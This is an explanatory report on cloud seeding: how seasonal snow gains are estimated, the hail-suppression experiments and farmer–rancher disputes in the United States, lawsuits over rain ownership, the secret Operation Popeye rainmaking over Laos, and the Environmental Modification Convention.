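The values of *a* and *b* depend on the size and shape of the snowflakes. Friedrich and colleagues chose the values that best matched their snow gauges, then tried many others from earlier research. If *b* is 2, an echo of 100 means 1 millimeter per hour when *a* is 100 but 0.45 when *a* is 500.

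The snow averaged between 0.05 and 0.14 millimeters of water over the areas where it fell. Such small amounts are hard to confirm on the ground. On January 31, one gauge recorded 0.25 millimeters as the seeded lines passed, but a second gauge beside it recorded light snow throughout, with no noticeable increase. The estimates also assume that the seeded parts of the cloud would have produced no snow without seeding. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that these parts might have produced some, although the natural radar echoes nearby were weaker.

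They also picked days with little or no natural snow, when the lines stood out. Multiplying these totals by the number of storms in a winter would therefore not give a reliable seasonal total. Even among the three days, the yield ranged from about 25 acre-feet per effective run on January 20 to about 140 on January 31, with roughly the same amount of silver iodide each time.

### From a cloud to a winter

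French and colleagues described their work as the first of several steps. The next is to find out how often suitable conditions occur in a region, and the one after that is to add up the extra snow over a whole season. Gannet Hallar, an atmospheric scientist quoted in Derouin's *Researchers quantify a seeded snowpack* (2020), likewise distinguished more precipitation at one point from more over a whole basin. Sarah Tessendorf, one of the SNOWIE scientists, pointed out in UCAR's *Scientists demonstrate that cloud seeding can generate snowfall* that ski resorts may care only about selected days, but water managers need snow that builds up all winter and runs off in spring.

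The percentage gain over a season is smaller than the gain in a successful storm. If 30% of a winter's snow falls in storms that crews can seed, and seeding increases the snow from those storms by 10%, the winter total rises by 3%. Some of the extra snow never reaches a reservoir because it evaporates or plants take up the meltwater.

Researchers now estimate seasonal gains with computer models, which can run the same storm with and without silver iodide. *A Numerical Evaluation of the Impact of Operational Ground-Based Glaciogenic Cloud Seeding* applies this method to 190 storms seeded over ten winters in Wyoming's Wind River Range. It repeats the calculation with different assumptions about how ice forms and what the air contains. This avoids waiting centuries for a clear difference between seeded and unseeded averages, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model. SNOWIE's measurements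 are valuable partly because modelers can check their simulated seeding against them.

Even after all this work, GAO's December 2024 review put the range of estimated gains at 0 to 20%. GAO cited the World Meteorological Organization's judgment that scientists now understand the chain of events in winter mountain clouds reasonably well but are much less certain about summer clouds. An analysis of summer seeding in North Dakota from 1977 to 2018 found an average gain of 3%, but seven of its nine comparisons failed even a lenient significance test. GAO also cited a 2022 review, which found that people often quote a gain of 5 to 15% but rarely mention the uncertainty.

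GAO's Karen Howard told the Arizona Daily Star that "we have no estimate" of how much new water seeding could supply in the Colorado River basin, where several states pay for seeding. State and local agencies in nine states nevertheless spent or planned to spend at least $20 million on seeding in 2024, according to GAO. The 2024 review included a policy option to make evaluation a condition of a seeding permit. Outsiders now have little information for evaluating a program. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) criticizes NOAA, which collects operators' reports, for not giving the public complete and useful information.

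### Alaska, August 2026

Rainmaker, which critics blamed for the 2025 Texas flood, has since applied the Idaho method to its own flights. On the night of August 22, 2026, two of its drones flew seven seeding missions over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula and burned 19 flares containing about 374 grams of silver iodide. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026), published on August 24, identifies seven seeding signatures on a government weather radar. The company estimates that the seeding produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of new precipitation, with an average of 57.6.

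The conditions were harder to interpret than in Idaho. Natural rain and snow fell throughout, though weakening, and the cloud tops had already turned to ice. Rainmaker's balloons detected supercooled water only intermittently and measured a relative humidity of about 83% at the seeding level. Ice crystals need about 91% to grow at −10 °C, so if the reading was accurate, the air was too dry for them. Humidity sensors can read too low in cold cloud, and the air may have been moister where the drones flew, so the reading doesn't refute the result. But it makes it more plausible that natural precipitation was mistaken for a seeding signature.

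The company's range is much narrower than the 5th to 95th percentile ranges for Idaho. Friedrich and colleagues varied the conversion from radar echo to precipitation, but this does not account for the chance that some of the precipitation would have fallen without seeding.

An independent group could test the signatures with very few flights. On half of the missions, chosen at random, the drones would carry dummy flares without silver iodide. Analysts who did not know which flights were real would look for radar signatures. With seven real missions and seven dummies, a guesser would identify all seven real ones once in 3,432 tries. If the analysts saw as many signatures behind the dummies as behind the real flares, the company's estimate would lose its basis.

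Such a group would also need gauges under the expected lines and instruments inside the cloud. Researchers in Switzerland have already worked this way with drones. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* describes how they released silver iodide 1 to 4 kilometers upwind of a site full of instruments. They chose winter cloud layers that change little from hour to hour, so they could repeat the experiment and vary one condition at a time. They wanted to learn how ice grows and had no commercial stake in producing more water.

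## Hail suppression and the farmers who opposed it

Hail can destroy a field of barley or an apple crop in minutes, but it does little harm to pasture. Drought mainly harms pasture where barley growers can irrigate and ranchers can't. When American growers began hiring cloud seeders to suppress hail in the 1950s, many of their neighbors believed the seeding flights were reducing their rainfall. The growers chose and paid for the seeding, but any loss of rain would mostly hurt people who had not been asked.

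### More stones, smaller stones

A hailstone starts as an embryo, a small particle of ice that a strong updraft holds in the cloud while supercooled water freezes onto it. According to the usual theory of hail suppression, explained in *Hail Suppression and Society* (Farhar, Changnon and colleagues, 1977), silver iodide creates many more embryos to compete for the water, so each gets a smaller share and none grows large.

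If the amount of water is fixed, the theory promises a great deal. Suppose *N* stones of diameter *D* share the water. Their combined volume stays the same, so *D* shrinks with the cube root of *N*. A stone's speed rises roughly with the square root of its diameter, which makes the energy of each kilogram of hail proportional to *D*. The total energy *E* is therefore

E ∝ D ∝ N^(−1/3)

If the same amount of water formed ten times as many hailstones, each would have 46% of the original diameter, and together they would hit the ground with 46% of the original energy. Smaller stones also melt more on the way down. But if the storm has more water than its embryos can collect, each added embryo becomes another full-sized stone, and seeding makes the hail worse.

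Soviet scientists used artillery shells and rockets to put silver iodide into storms over farmland in the south of the country. They aimed at the zone of the cloud where they thought large supercooled drops accumulated. By the 1960s they were reporting 50 to 80% less crop damage (Changnon, Davis and colleagues, 1977, *Hail Suppression Impacts and Issues*). In 1968 a report from the US National Science Foundation called for an American test of the method, although one section of the report showed that the Soviet checks on the results were unrealistic.

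### The test in Colorado

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) ran the National Hail Research Experiment, which began seeding clouds in northeastern Colorado in 1972. Its scientists picked days that looked likely to bring hail and seeded clouds on about half of them, chosen at random. For two summers, planes released silver iodide below the clouds. In 1974 the planes also fired small rockets upward. The scientists had considered launching larger rockets from the ground but didn't want them to land on the main street of Fort Morgan, former NCAR director John Firor recalled in an interview with Rabson (1999), in *NCAR's assault on the hail problem*.

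*Results of a Randomized Hail Suppression Experiment in Northeast Colorado* (1979) compares 27 seeded days with 30 unseeded days over three summers. When hail fell, the seeded days had 14% more hail by mass and 19% more rain, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error were so wide that the true effect of seeding could have been anything from a substantial reduction in hail to a large increase. The paper attributes this uncertainty to the small sample and the great natural variability of hail.

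The sample was even less informative than its size suggests, because a fifth of the storms produced four-fifths of the hail. David Atlas, the experiment's second director, remembered a comparison of about 34 storms in which the seeded ones had produced less hail. Moving a single storm from one group to the other would have reversed the result. The scientists had also changed the seeding method, study area and hail sensors between years, and had miscalibrated the radar they used to choose clouds.

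The measurements inside the clouds were more useful. They showed no zone of large supercooled drops, and most precipitation began as ice. Brant Foote and Keith Browning studied a supercell, a large, long-lived rotating thunderstorm, and concluded that it held far more moisture than seeding could use up. Seeding would probably have increased the hail. Atlas said carrying enough silver iodide would have taken a fleet of 747s. These findings convinced him that the seeding should stop, and it ended two years early.

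### Soviet rockets over Switzerland

The Colorado scientists had only approximated the Soviet method. Swiss, French and Italian researchers then tested it with Soviet rockets and launchers in Grossversuch IV ("large-scale experiment IV"), which ran from 1977 to 1982 over about 1,300 square kilometers of central Switzerland. Federer wrote in *Swiss Randomized Hail Suppression Experiment, Grossversuch IV* that the aim was to find out whether the method could work in Central Europe.

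The researchers randomly assigned 37 days to seeding and 46 to no seeding. On seeding days, crews were supposed to fire a rocket every five minutes into any storm cell whose radar echo passed a set strength. Each of the larger rockets released about 100 grams of silver iodide. The researchers used radar to estimate the energy of the hail from 113 cells on seeding days and 140 on the other days.

The crews launched only about half of the prescribed rockets, and 20 of the 113 cells got none. The evaluation published in 1986 found no reduction in hail and reported "some trend to larger seeded hail energy", but drew no firm conclusion. Its main test used the logarithm of hail energy, which keeps a few violent storms from dominating the result but also gives less weight to the storms that do most of the damage. On that scale, a storm with 1,000 units of energy counts only about three times as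 much as a storm with 10.

*A Re-Evaluation of the Swiss Hail Suppression Experiment Using Permutation Techniques* (2021) reanalyzes the raw hail energies and gives more weight to cells that the crews seeded properly. In this analysis, seeded cells produced about three times as much hail energy as unseeded ones, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

That is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The trial randomized which days to seed, but not how many rockets the crews managed to fire at each storm. If they seeded large, long-lasting storms more fully, well-seeded storms would have more hail even if the silver iodide did nothing. The 1986 evaluation had kept the poorly seeded cells in the seeded group to avoid this kind of bias. The new analysis was also done after the data were known. Still, none of this supports the Soviet claim. With half the rockets missing,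 the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from better seeding, but it shows no sign of one.

Commercial and state programs looked more successful. Changnon and colleagues collected estimates that programs in Texas, the Dakotas and South Africa reduced hail damage by 20 to 48%. But most of these programs weren't randomized, and growers often hire a seeder just after a very bad year, when the next few years would probably be better even without seeding. In a 1975 survey of weather scientists, 59% said they didn't know how much crop damage seeding could reliably prevent. The median estimate from the rest was 25%.

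### Three percent of the rain

A group in the Colorado experiment also studied whether hail suppression would be worthwhile if it worked. Much of the land was in pasture and hay. The group calculated that if seeding prevented 15% of the hail but also removed 3% of the total precipitation, the gains and losses would cancel. Firor said this finding helped the center decide to stop early.

Even when the total effect is zero, some people can gain a lot while others lose a lot. A barley grower who irrigates would keep most of the benefit from less hail, and a rancher would bear most of the loss from less rain. No one knew whether seeding to suppress hail reduced rain at all. The seeders said it should, if anything, increase rain slightly, and the measured differences in Colorado were in that direction. But a 3% loss would be almost impossible to detect. If seasonal rainfall has a standard deviation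 of 30%, as in the earlier example of seeding for rain, a simple comparison would need about 1,570 seeded seasons and as many unseeded ones. Even with a very good control area, it would need about 300 of each.

### Barley and cattle in the San Luis Valley

The San Luis Valley in southern Colorado gets about 6.5 inches of rain a year. The brewing company Coors bought barley from farmers there who irrigated their fields, and in 1967 it hired a firm to seed clouds to suppress hail. By 1969 the program also aimed to increase rain while the barley grew and to reduce it at harvest, when moisture spoils the crop. About 75% of the local economy depended on ranching, and the ranchers welcomed rain at almost any time.

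The seeders later denied intending to reduce rain, but by then a drought had set in. Ranchers had no part in the decision to seed, and many blamed the planes for the drought. One of the firm's meteorologists resigned and accused it of drying out the valley. The barley growers also had reason to doubt the program, because an insurance company set up in 1970 to support the seeding and cover hail losses paid out more than $1 million in 1971 and failed.

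Opponents helped pass a state law in 1972 that required a public hearing before each permit. About 600 people attended the first hearing. The state granted the permit, and two weeks later someone dynamited a trailer full of the project's equipment, causing about $50,000 in damage. That November, voters in five counties rejected weather modification by four to one in an unofficial ballot.

At the next hearing, in March 1973, local farmers and ranchers said they had seen clouds disappear after seeding. Scientists defended the program but disagreed among themselves. A state advisory committee recommended against a new permit and gave the vote as its main reason. The growers went to court and lost in *Atmospherics, Inc. v. Ten Eyck*, the first weather modification case in which a judge took account of a public vote. Summer seeding stopped, although Coors threatened to buy 10% less barley for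 every season without it.

Nobody had shown that the seeding reduced rain. The vote was evidence only of what residents wanted, but the permit law required no other evidence.

### Orchards in the Blue Ridge

Severe hail in 1956 damaged orchards in the area where Pennsylvania, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia lie close together. The growers hired a cloud seeder for 1957, although they had failed to get the approval of county farm advisers and meteorologists at Pennsylvania State University. The region was in a drought, and many people objected. The rain then returned, and there was little opposition for about five years. When 1962 turned very dry, the opponents organized. People vandalized equipment and, according to Firor, shot at planes they thought were seeding.

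In 1964 several Pennsylvania townships banned cloud seeding. The orchard owners suspended their program the next year, but a Fulton County court still heard two cases about seeding in 1968. In one, opponents sought an injunction against the growers' association, claiming that seeding reduced rain, and lost because they could not prove harm. In the other, Ayr Township had prosecuted a man named Fulk for running a ground-based seeding generator. The court upheld the ban and his conviction. The township had to prove only that Fulk had seeded, not that the seeding had any effect.

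Maryland banned weather modification for several years, and Pennsylvania and West Virginia passed laws so strict that seeding became practically impossible. Some opponents still believed that planes were seeding in secret, and Pennsylvania's state police looked for the culprits but found none. A ban could end a seeding program without convincing people in the next dry summer that it had ended.

### Two lawsuits in Texas

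In the late 1950s, ranchers in west Texas successfully sued Southwest Weather Research, a company that was seeding clouds to protect farmers' crops from hail. The experts disagreed, so the trial judge relied on the ranchers' testimony about what they had seen in the sky and issued a temporary injunction. In 1958 an appeals court held that a landowner is entitled to "such precipitation as Nature deigns to bestow". It kept the injunction but limited it to the sky over the plaintiffs' own land.

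The ranchers' evidence was weak by scientific standards. Many thunderclouds fade within an hour on their own, and seeders choose clouds that are near their peak, so a watcher will often see a cloud shrink after a plane seeds it. But a temporary injunction only preserves the existing situation until a full trial. To get one, the ranchers had to show that they probably had a right and would probably suffer harm, which is less than they would have had to prove to win damages.

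A similar case in 1974 had the opposite outcome. Irrigating farmers around Plainview and Littlefield, in the Texas Panhandle, had been paying for hail suppression since 1970. Farmers without irrigation thought it was reducing their rainfall. They hired a meteorologist, who concluded that it was "not possible to reject the hypothesis" that seeding had reduced rainfall in certain areas. This conclusion reflects how little the data could show, since they also couldn't rule out many hypotheses that favored the seeders.

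The judge heard five days of testimony in *Lumsden v. Atmospherics*. Local residents again described vanishing clouds. This time the defense had scientists who had studied the area's rainfall, found no change, and estimated that hail damage had fallen by 40%. The judge refused the injunction. The rainfall study was better evidence than the residents' memories, but it could not have detected a loss of a few percent. The hail records were also thin. Changnon, who evaluated the project's first four years, found only three weather stations in and around the seeded counties with good records of hail days.

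The opponents had also won an unofficial vote in 1971, but it had no effect. Texas law required the state board to issue a permit to anyone who qualified. The opponents persuaded the legislature to give the board discretion from 1976 and to require a local hearing if 25 people asked for one. They failed to get a binding county vote. After hearings in both towns, the state granted another permit in May 1976, for one year.

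### Who owns the moisture in a cloud

Ranchers could recover damages for lost rain only if a court accepted that the rain was theirs. Changnon and colleagues found that few states had answered the question of who owns the rain, and that their answers conflicted.

| State | Position on water in the clouds |
|---|---|
| New York (court, 1950) | Landowners have no property right in it |
| Texas (court, 1958) | Landowners have a right to the rain that nature would bring |
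| Pennsylvania (court, 1968) | Landowners have a right to it, but government-authorized seeding can override that right |
| Colorado (statute) | It belongs to the public, to be allocated like river water |
| Utah (statute) | Water from seeding joins the state's supply, and the oldest water rights come first |

The disagreement comes partly from the two American systems of river law. In eastern states, people who own land along a stream share the right to use it, so by analogy the people under a cloud would share its water. In western states, the first person to divert water and put it to use has priority, even over those who live along the stream, so a seeder who "diverts" a cloud could acquire a right to it. Neither analogy fits well, because a cloud has no banks, most of its water may never fall, and people can't easily see how much rain a seeder has taken from it.

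### The burden of proof

Even a plaintiff with a right to the rain had to prove that the seeding caused the loss. Of 15 major weather modification suits filed by 1977, courts had decided 13, and the seeders or their sponsors had won 11. Their two losses were the Southwest Weather Research case and Fulk's criminal conviction. The list of these suits does not mention the permanent injunction that, by Fleming's account, residents of the Catskills obtained against New York City.

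Plaintiffs argued variously that seeding was trespass, negligence, a nuisance, or an activity so dangerous that the operator should pay for any harm, however careful the work. Under all four theories, they had to prove that the seeding had caused their own losses, so proof that seeding generally reduces rain would not have been enough. Plaintiffs struggled to find persuasive experts, while defendants could call people from the seeding business, whom the courts accepted as experts.

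When the effect of seeding is too small to measure, the outcome of a case depends on who has the burden of proof. The seeding continues if ranchers must prove that they lost 3% of their rain, and stops if growers must prove that nobody did. Courts mostly put the burden on the ranchers, as they do with plaintiffs in ordinary disputes over damage, even though the growers had started the seeding and their contractor kept the records.

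Some states adjusted their liability rules. In Pennsylvania and West Virginia, victims no longer had to prove that a seeder was at fault, but they still had to prove that seeding had caused the damage. Texas, Illinois and North Dakota declared by statute that weather modification was not an unusually dangerous activity. Colorado let a state advisory board make a preliminary finding on causation, which either side could use in court.

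Opponents could also stop a program without proving their case at a full trial. In 1956 an orchard owner in Washington state blamed a damaging cloudburst on hail suppression and got a temporary order halting the seeding for the rest of the season. The court did not make the order permanent, because there was no proof that the seeding had caused the flood, but by then the program had lost its support. Lobbying cost less than suing and was more effective in this period.

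### Who should decide

In 1975 the National Science Foundation began funding the assessment by Changnon and colleagues, which covered the law, economics and sociology of hail suppression as well as the science. By the time they finished, the national hail program had spent at least $25 million. Nobody had studied who would gain or lose from the program before it began. They concluded that any effect on rain would matter more to the economy and society than the effect on hail.

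It also found that scientists and officials usually wanted to keep control of seeding decisions, while many residents wanted a say. In four surveys in Illinois, Colorado and South Dakota, 50 to 59% of respondents thought local people should decide whether to start or continue a seeding experiment. Farhar and colleagues recommended that state and local bodies make these decisions with the active participation of everyone who might be affected. They suggested a referendum if taxes were to pay for the seeding. They also called for a way to compensate people with legitimate claims, but admitted that nobody had yet devised a workable one. Compensation is difficult for the same reason a lawsuit is, because someone must first decide whose loss the seeding caused.

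States had already begun to make the process more public. By 1975, 23 states required projects to register or obtain a permit, 18 required public notice, and six required a hearing. But legal notice did not ensure that people knew about a project. In South Dakota, after three seasons of a statewide program with an active publicity policy, only 45% of people surveyed in participating counties knew that their county was seeding.

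South Dakota's program also shows that local control does not guarantee lasting support. County commissioners chose whether their counties would join, and the number of participating counties rose from 26 in 1972 to 46 in 1974. Then drought deepened, and farmers and ranchers formed Citizens Against Cloud Seeding. In 1976 a bill to fund the program won a majority in the state senate but not the two-thirds it needed, and the statewide program closed.

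The weather seems to have influenced opposition at least as much as the way decisions were made. In Texas and the Blue Ridge, protests faded when it rained. The assessment's three detailed case studies all covered places that had a drought and where seeding had become controversial, so they cannot show how much of the anger came from being left out of decisions. The Colorado hail experiment offers some evidence that openness helps. Its managers met regularly with a council of local farmers, bankers and farm advisers, and announced their seeding plans on the radio each day. The announcements spoiled the plan to keep the people measuring hail from knowing which days were seeded, but no organized opposition formed. But residents apparently never heard the 1975 news that seeding might have increased the hail, so their acceptance was not fully informed.

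The outcome of a vote also depends on who can take part. Nebraska let counties form weather control districts that could levy taxes, but in 1960 its courts struck down the law because some property owners in a district lived outside it and could not vote on its creation. People downwind who owned nothing in a district were in an even weaker position. No one knew how far the effects reached, so no one could draw a boundary around everyone affected.

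In 1975 the San Luis Valley's barley growers wanted to seed winter clouds over the mountains to increase the snow that feeds the valley's streams. The ranchers who had opposed them over hail suppression objected at first, then agreed on the condition that a citizens' committee, chosen by both sides, could suspend the seeding at any time by majority vote. The ranchers did not have to prove that they had lost rain before the seeding could be stopped. The operator also contacted a committee member for clearance before each seeding decision. Agreement was easier to reach than it had been over hail because the ranchers also stood to gain from more water.

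## Rainmaking in the Vietnam War and the treaty that followed

From 1967 to 1972, the US Air Force secretly seeded clouds over Laos to turn enemy roads to mud. The program had several code names, the best known being Popeye. Its exposure helped bring about the Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977 and bans hostile changes to the weather. The convention barely restricts peaceful changes, even when they do as much harm.

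### Mud on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of mostly unpaved roads through the mountains of Laos. Bombing had failed to close the trail, but the monsoon made it nearly impassable each year. In the summer of 1966 Leonard Sullivan, an official in the Pentagon's research office, proposed lengthening the wet season, according to The VVA Veteran's *Mucking It Up on the Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2023). Pierre St. Amand, who later sat on the Rapid City board of inquiry, led a test in Laos that October.

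The fullest official account is the US Senate's *Weather Modification* (1974), which includes the transcript of a secret hearing on March 20, 1974. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster explained the method to Senators Claiborne Pell and Clifford Case. It was a form of dynamic seeding, meant to make the whole cloud grow. A plane entered a growing cloud and dropped cartridges that burned for about 36 seconds as they fell, releasing silver iodide or lead iodide. The effect normally lasted about half an hour, but in nearly perfect conditions it might last six hours and cover an area 20 miles across.

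Three weather planes and two reconnaissance jets flew the missions from Thailand, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year.

| Year | Approved area | Flights | Cartridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Laos and parts of North Vietnam; a valley in South Vietnam added in September | 591 | 6,570 |
| 1968 | Similar, but no seeding over North Vietnam after November 1 | 734 | 7,420 |
| 1969 | As in 1968, without North Vietnam | 528 | 9,457 |
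| 1970 | Revised areas of Laos | 277 | 8,312 |
| 1971 | As in 1970 | 333 | 11,288 |
| 1972 | Southern Laos and parts of Cambodia and South Vietnam | 139 | 4,362 |
| Total | | 2,602 | 47,409 |

The planners did consider the people living where the rain would fall. Intelligence analysts saw no significant danger to them, because the area was sparsely populated and its residents were used to heavy rain, lived in houses on stilts and mostly owned boats. Crews did not seed during tropical storms. Soyster said the seeding could not have caused drought in neighboring countries, because it affected probably less than 5% of the moisture in the air. These were reasonable precautions, but the people who wanted the rain made all of these judgments themselves, and no outsider could check them.

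### Who approved it and who did not know

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved the field test in September 1966. The State Department then provisionally approved the full program on the condition that it end if it became legally or politically controversial. Pentagon officials saw this condition as an attempt to kill the program. It also gave them a reason to keep the program secret, because people could not object to flights they did not know about. In early 1967 McNamara and President Lyndon Johnson approved regular operations, according to The VVA Veteran.

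By 1974 the Defense Department could no longer reconstruct that chain of approval for the Senate. Dennis Doolin, the deputy assistant secretary responsible for East Asia, testified that the defense secretary had approved the operations and that information about them had gone to the White House. He had not been able to find out whether the White House was being asked to approve the operations or only being informed of them, and some of the people involved had died. Pell asked for the names of those at the White House who had approved the program, but had not received them when the Senate published the hearing.

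About 1,400 people had clearance to know about the program over its lifetime. Doolin was not one of them, although Southeast Asia was his responsibility, and he learned of the program from a newspaper column. When he asked whether the seeding was depriving Thai rice fields of water, he was told that it wasn't and that he should not pursue the matter.

Nobody told the government of Thailand, where the planes were based, about the rainmaking. The government of Laos had agreed to attacks on the trail, and the Pentagon treated rainmaking as one of them. The US arms control agency did not know either. In Congress, the Pentagon told only the chairmen of four committees. In 1972 an interagency panel drafting American policy on weather modification asked what the military was doing in Southeast Asia, and the Pentagon refused to say because the information was too highly classified.

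The secrecy extended to the flight records. Crews logged the larger planes' missions as weather reconnaissance and filed ordinary weather reports, while the seeding results went through a separate channel. An investigator who obtained the normal records would have found nothing unusual.

### Counting cartridges instead of rain

The 1966 test appeared successful, but it could not show how much of the rain was due to seeding. Of 56 seedings, 48 produced a favorable response. According to a State Department memorandum quoted in Grey Dynamics' *Operation Popeye*, 82% of the seeded clouds soon rained, a rate it described as far above the natural one. The memorandum also reported that one seeded cloud drifted across the border into Vietnam and dropped nine inches of rain in four hours. However, the crews were looking for clouds with strong updrafts, many of which would have rained anyway, and they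 could not tell how many because they did not choose at random which ones to seed.

The Defense Intelligence Agency later estimated that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30% in limited areas. There were too few weather stations to measure the increase, so the agency calculated it from the number of cartridges used and the properties of the air, a method that assumed seeding worked.

Soyster cited June 1971 as an example of what the program could do. The crews judged 92% of their cartridges successful. Analysts counted a stretch of road as "influenced" if it lay under or near a seeded cloud, and as "interdicted" if pilots or photographs later confirmed significant water damage.

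| Dates in June 1971 | Cartridges | Roads "influenced" | Roads "interdicted" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 241 | 55 | 13 | 24% |
| 9–15 | 240 | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| 16–22 | 542 | 101 | 25 | 25% |
| 23–30 | 368 | 93 | 3 | 3% |

A typhoon brought heavy rain in the first of these weeks, and about the same share of roads was damaged as in the third week, when crews used more than twice as many cartridges. In the last week, crews used more cartridges than in the first, but hardly any roads were damaged. Two more tropical storms affected the area later in the month. The damage may therefore reflect natural rain more than seeding. Nobody reported what share of roads was damaged far from any seeded cloud, so there is nothing to compare these figures with.

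Soyster also noted that sensors detected more than 9,000 enemy movements a week in early April and fewer than 900 by the end of June. But he had already explained that the monsoon makes the roads nearly impassable by late June every year. He conceded that the results were "limited and unverifiable". Doolin doubted that anyone on the ground could tell 21 inches of rain from 23. According to The VVA Veteran, the North Vietnamese laid logs across the mud and kept the trail open.

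### The Defense Secretary's denial

The columnist Jack Anderson revealed the program in March 1971. Members of Congress then spent months asking the Pentagon about it. When the Pentagon's research director told Pell that the information was classified, Pell published the whole correspondence, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*. The code name was also in the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of the war. The Texas Observer (1972) quotes an item from March 1967 that lists "Operation Pop Eye" among the options for Laos.

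On April 18, 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird testified publicly before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. When asked about weather modification, he said that "we have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam." But crews had dropped 1,115 cartridges there in 1967 and 1968. Laird, who took office in 1969, wrote to the committee in January 1974 that he had only just learned of those flights.

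That may be true, but his answer was still misleading because it left out Laos. Crews had used about 70% of all the cartridges since 1969, nearly all of them while Laird ran the department. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also sent the defense secretary periodic reports on the program.

His correction was secret too. The committee asked to publish the letter because the original statement had been public. In February 1974, the Pentagon insisted that it remain classified. The public could read it only when the Senate released the hearing that May, two years after the denial. Pell said he didn't think anyone in the room understood why the program had been so secret.

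Even the hearing did not produce a full and accurate account. Pell asked about chemicals dropped on the trail to make the mud more slippery, and Major General Ray Furlong said he did not think the Defense Department had done it. The VVA Veteran describes how Air Force planes dropped ingredients from a laundry detergent on the trail for this purpose in 1967. When Pell asked whether the government had carried out any other military weather modification, Doolin and his colleagues said they could speak only for their own department. Davis (1973), in *Weather Warfare*, recounts that the journalist Seymour Hersh had already reported in July 1972 that the CIA seeded clouds over Hue in 1963. The CIA's *Weather Modification in Southeast Asia*, a one-page note released in 2017, confirms that the agency experimented with rainmaking in the region.

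Pell also asked whether the seeding had contributed to severe floods in North Vietnam. Doolin said no rainmaking was under way at the time. The Pentagon also reported that the seeding had little effect, which makes it unlikely to have played a large part in any flood. But the false flight logs and Laird's denial had given people little reason to believe the Pentagon.

### From Pell's draft to the convention

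Some witnesses saw nothing wrong with the seeding itself. Doolin said he would rather an enemy stopped him with a rainstorm than with bombs. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told the subcommittee in January 1974 that it was hard to see why it should be illegal to muddy a road but legal to blow up the soldiers at the end of it. But Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, called it "grotesquely immoral" to turn knowledge developed for human welfare into a weapon. Pell worried less about rain than about the weapons that might follow, such as hurricanes that a government could create and aim.

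In July 1973 the Senate adopted Pell's resolution asking the government to seek a treaty. His draft would have banned any use of weather modification as a weapon, however small its effects, as well as research toward such weapons. Taubenfeld thought this was too broad, because it might forbid an air force to clear fog from a runway, and too narrow, because it would do nothing about a country that improved its own weather in ways that harmed its neighbors. He considered the second problem the greater danger to peace. He proposed that states be free to modify their own weather only if the other countries affected consented, but admitted that scientists could not yet identify all of those countries. A consent rule would also favor countries that already had good weather.

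In July 1972 the US government renounced hostile *climate* modification, according to FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *International Aspects of Weather Modification* (1972) shows that by the start of August President Nixon had also given a committee of senior officials the job of setting guidelines for American weather modification with international aspects. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly called for measures to overcome the dangers of the military use of these techniques, and their proposals led to negotiations in Geneva. The UN General Assembly approved the resulting convention in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions.

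### What the convention bans

Under Article I, member countries promise not to engage in "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The ban applies only when a country uses them "as the means of destruction, damage or injury to any other State Party". This wording meets Taubenfeld's objection about fog, because clearing a runway doesn't in itself damage another country. It also leaves countries outside the treaty unprotected. Members may not help or encourage other states to engage in such use. The convention doesn't ban research.

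Article II defines the techniques as those that change the Earth or outer space through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The definition includes the atmosphere, so it covers cloud seeding and attempts to steer storms. It excludes accidental changes, such as those from pollution.

The negotiators defined the three thresholds in a set of understandings that are not formally part of the treaty. The text is in FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

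| Threshold | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | Covers an area of several hundred square kilometers |
| Long-lasting | Lasts for months, or about a season |
| Severe | Seriously disrupts or harms human life, natural and economic resources or other assets |

Any one of these is enough, because the article joins them with "or", as Chatham House's *Geoengineering* (2022) points out. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, uses similar words but joins them with "and". But the protocol forbids methods of war that "may be expected" to do such damage to the natural environment, even if the damage is not intended. The protocol applies only in armed conflict, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross fact sheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026).

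It is uncertain whether the convention would have covered Popeye. A storm 20 miles across covers about 810 square kilometers, which is widespread by the agreed definition, and Popeye was meant to have a long-lasting effect by lengthening the rainy season. The understandings also list changes in clouds and rainfall among the possible results of hostile use, with effects that could reasonably be expected to meet the thresholds. But the Pentagon could have replied that its seeding had no measurable effect. At a hearing in January 1976, Pell observed that the thresholds seemed to ban anything militarily effective and permit only what was not. He asked why anyone would want to preserve an ineffective option. The official who answered, a Mr. Davies, gave no clear reason.

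Under Article III, the convention "shall not hinder" peaceful use, and the parties promise to share scientific information about it. The negotiators added that the treaty does not deal with whether a particular peaceful use is lawful under other rules.

### Three diverted storms

Suppose a government pushes a hurricane away from its own coast and the storm strikes a neighboring country. The government has clearly manipulated a natural process deliberately, and the damage is severe. But the convention doesn't forbid this, because the government's purpose was to protect itself and the neighbor's losses were a side effect. The convention would forbid it if the government had aimed the storm at the neighbor to hurt it, even if the storm's path and the damage were identical.

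The convention is hard to apply to a government that knew where the storm would go and did not care. It does not define "hostile", so lawyers could argue over whether such indifference is enough to breach it, but the words "as the means of" suggest that it isn't. Mandala Projects' *Rain-Making, International Disputes, and Creation of an Event Registry* imagines two countries in the same drought. One seeds clouds to relieve its own people, the other believes that its rain has been stolen, and both may be sincere.

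The convention does not directly bind a private company that diverts the storm, because only states can join. Article IV requires each party to take whatever measures it considers necessary to prevent violations anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The Red Cross committee says this should include criminal laws that also apply abroad. A government that hired the company to attack a neighbor would itself violate the convention. But a company that was protecting its clients' property has no hostile purpose, so its government has no violation to prevent. The neighbor would have to rely on other law, such as the general duty of states not to let activities on their territory seriously harm other countries, and would still need to prove that the company moved the storm.

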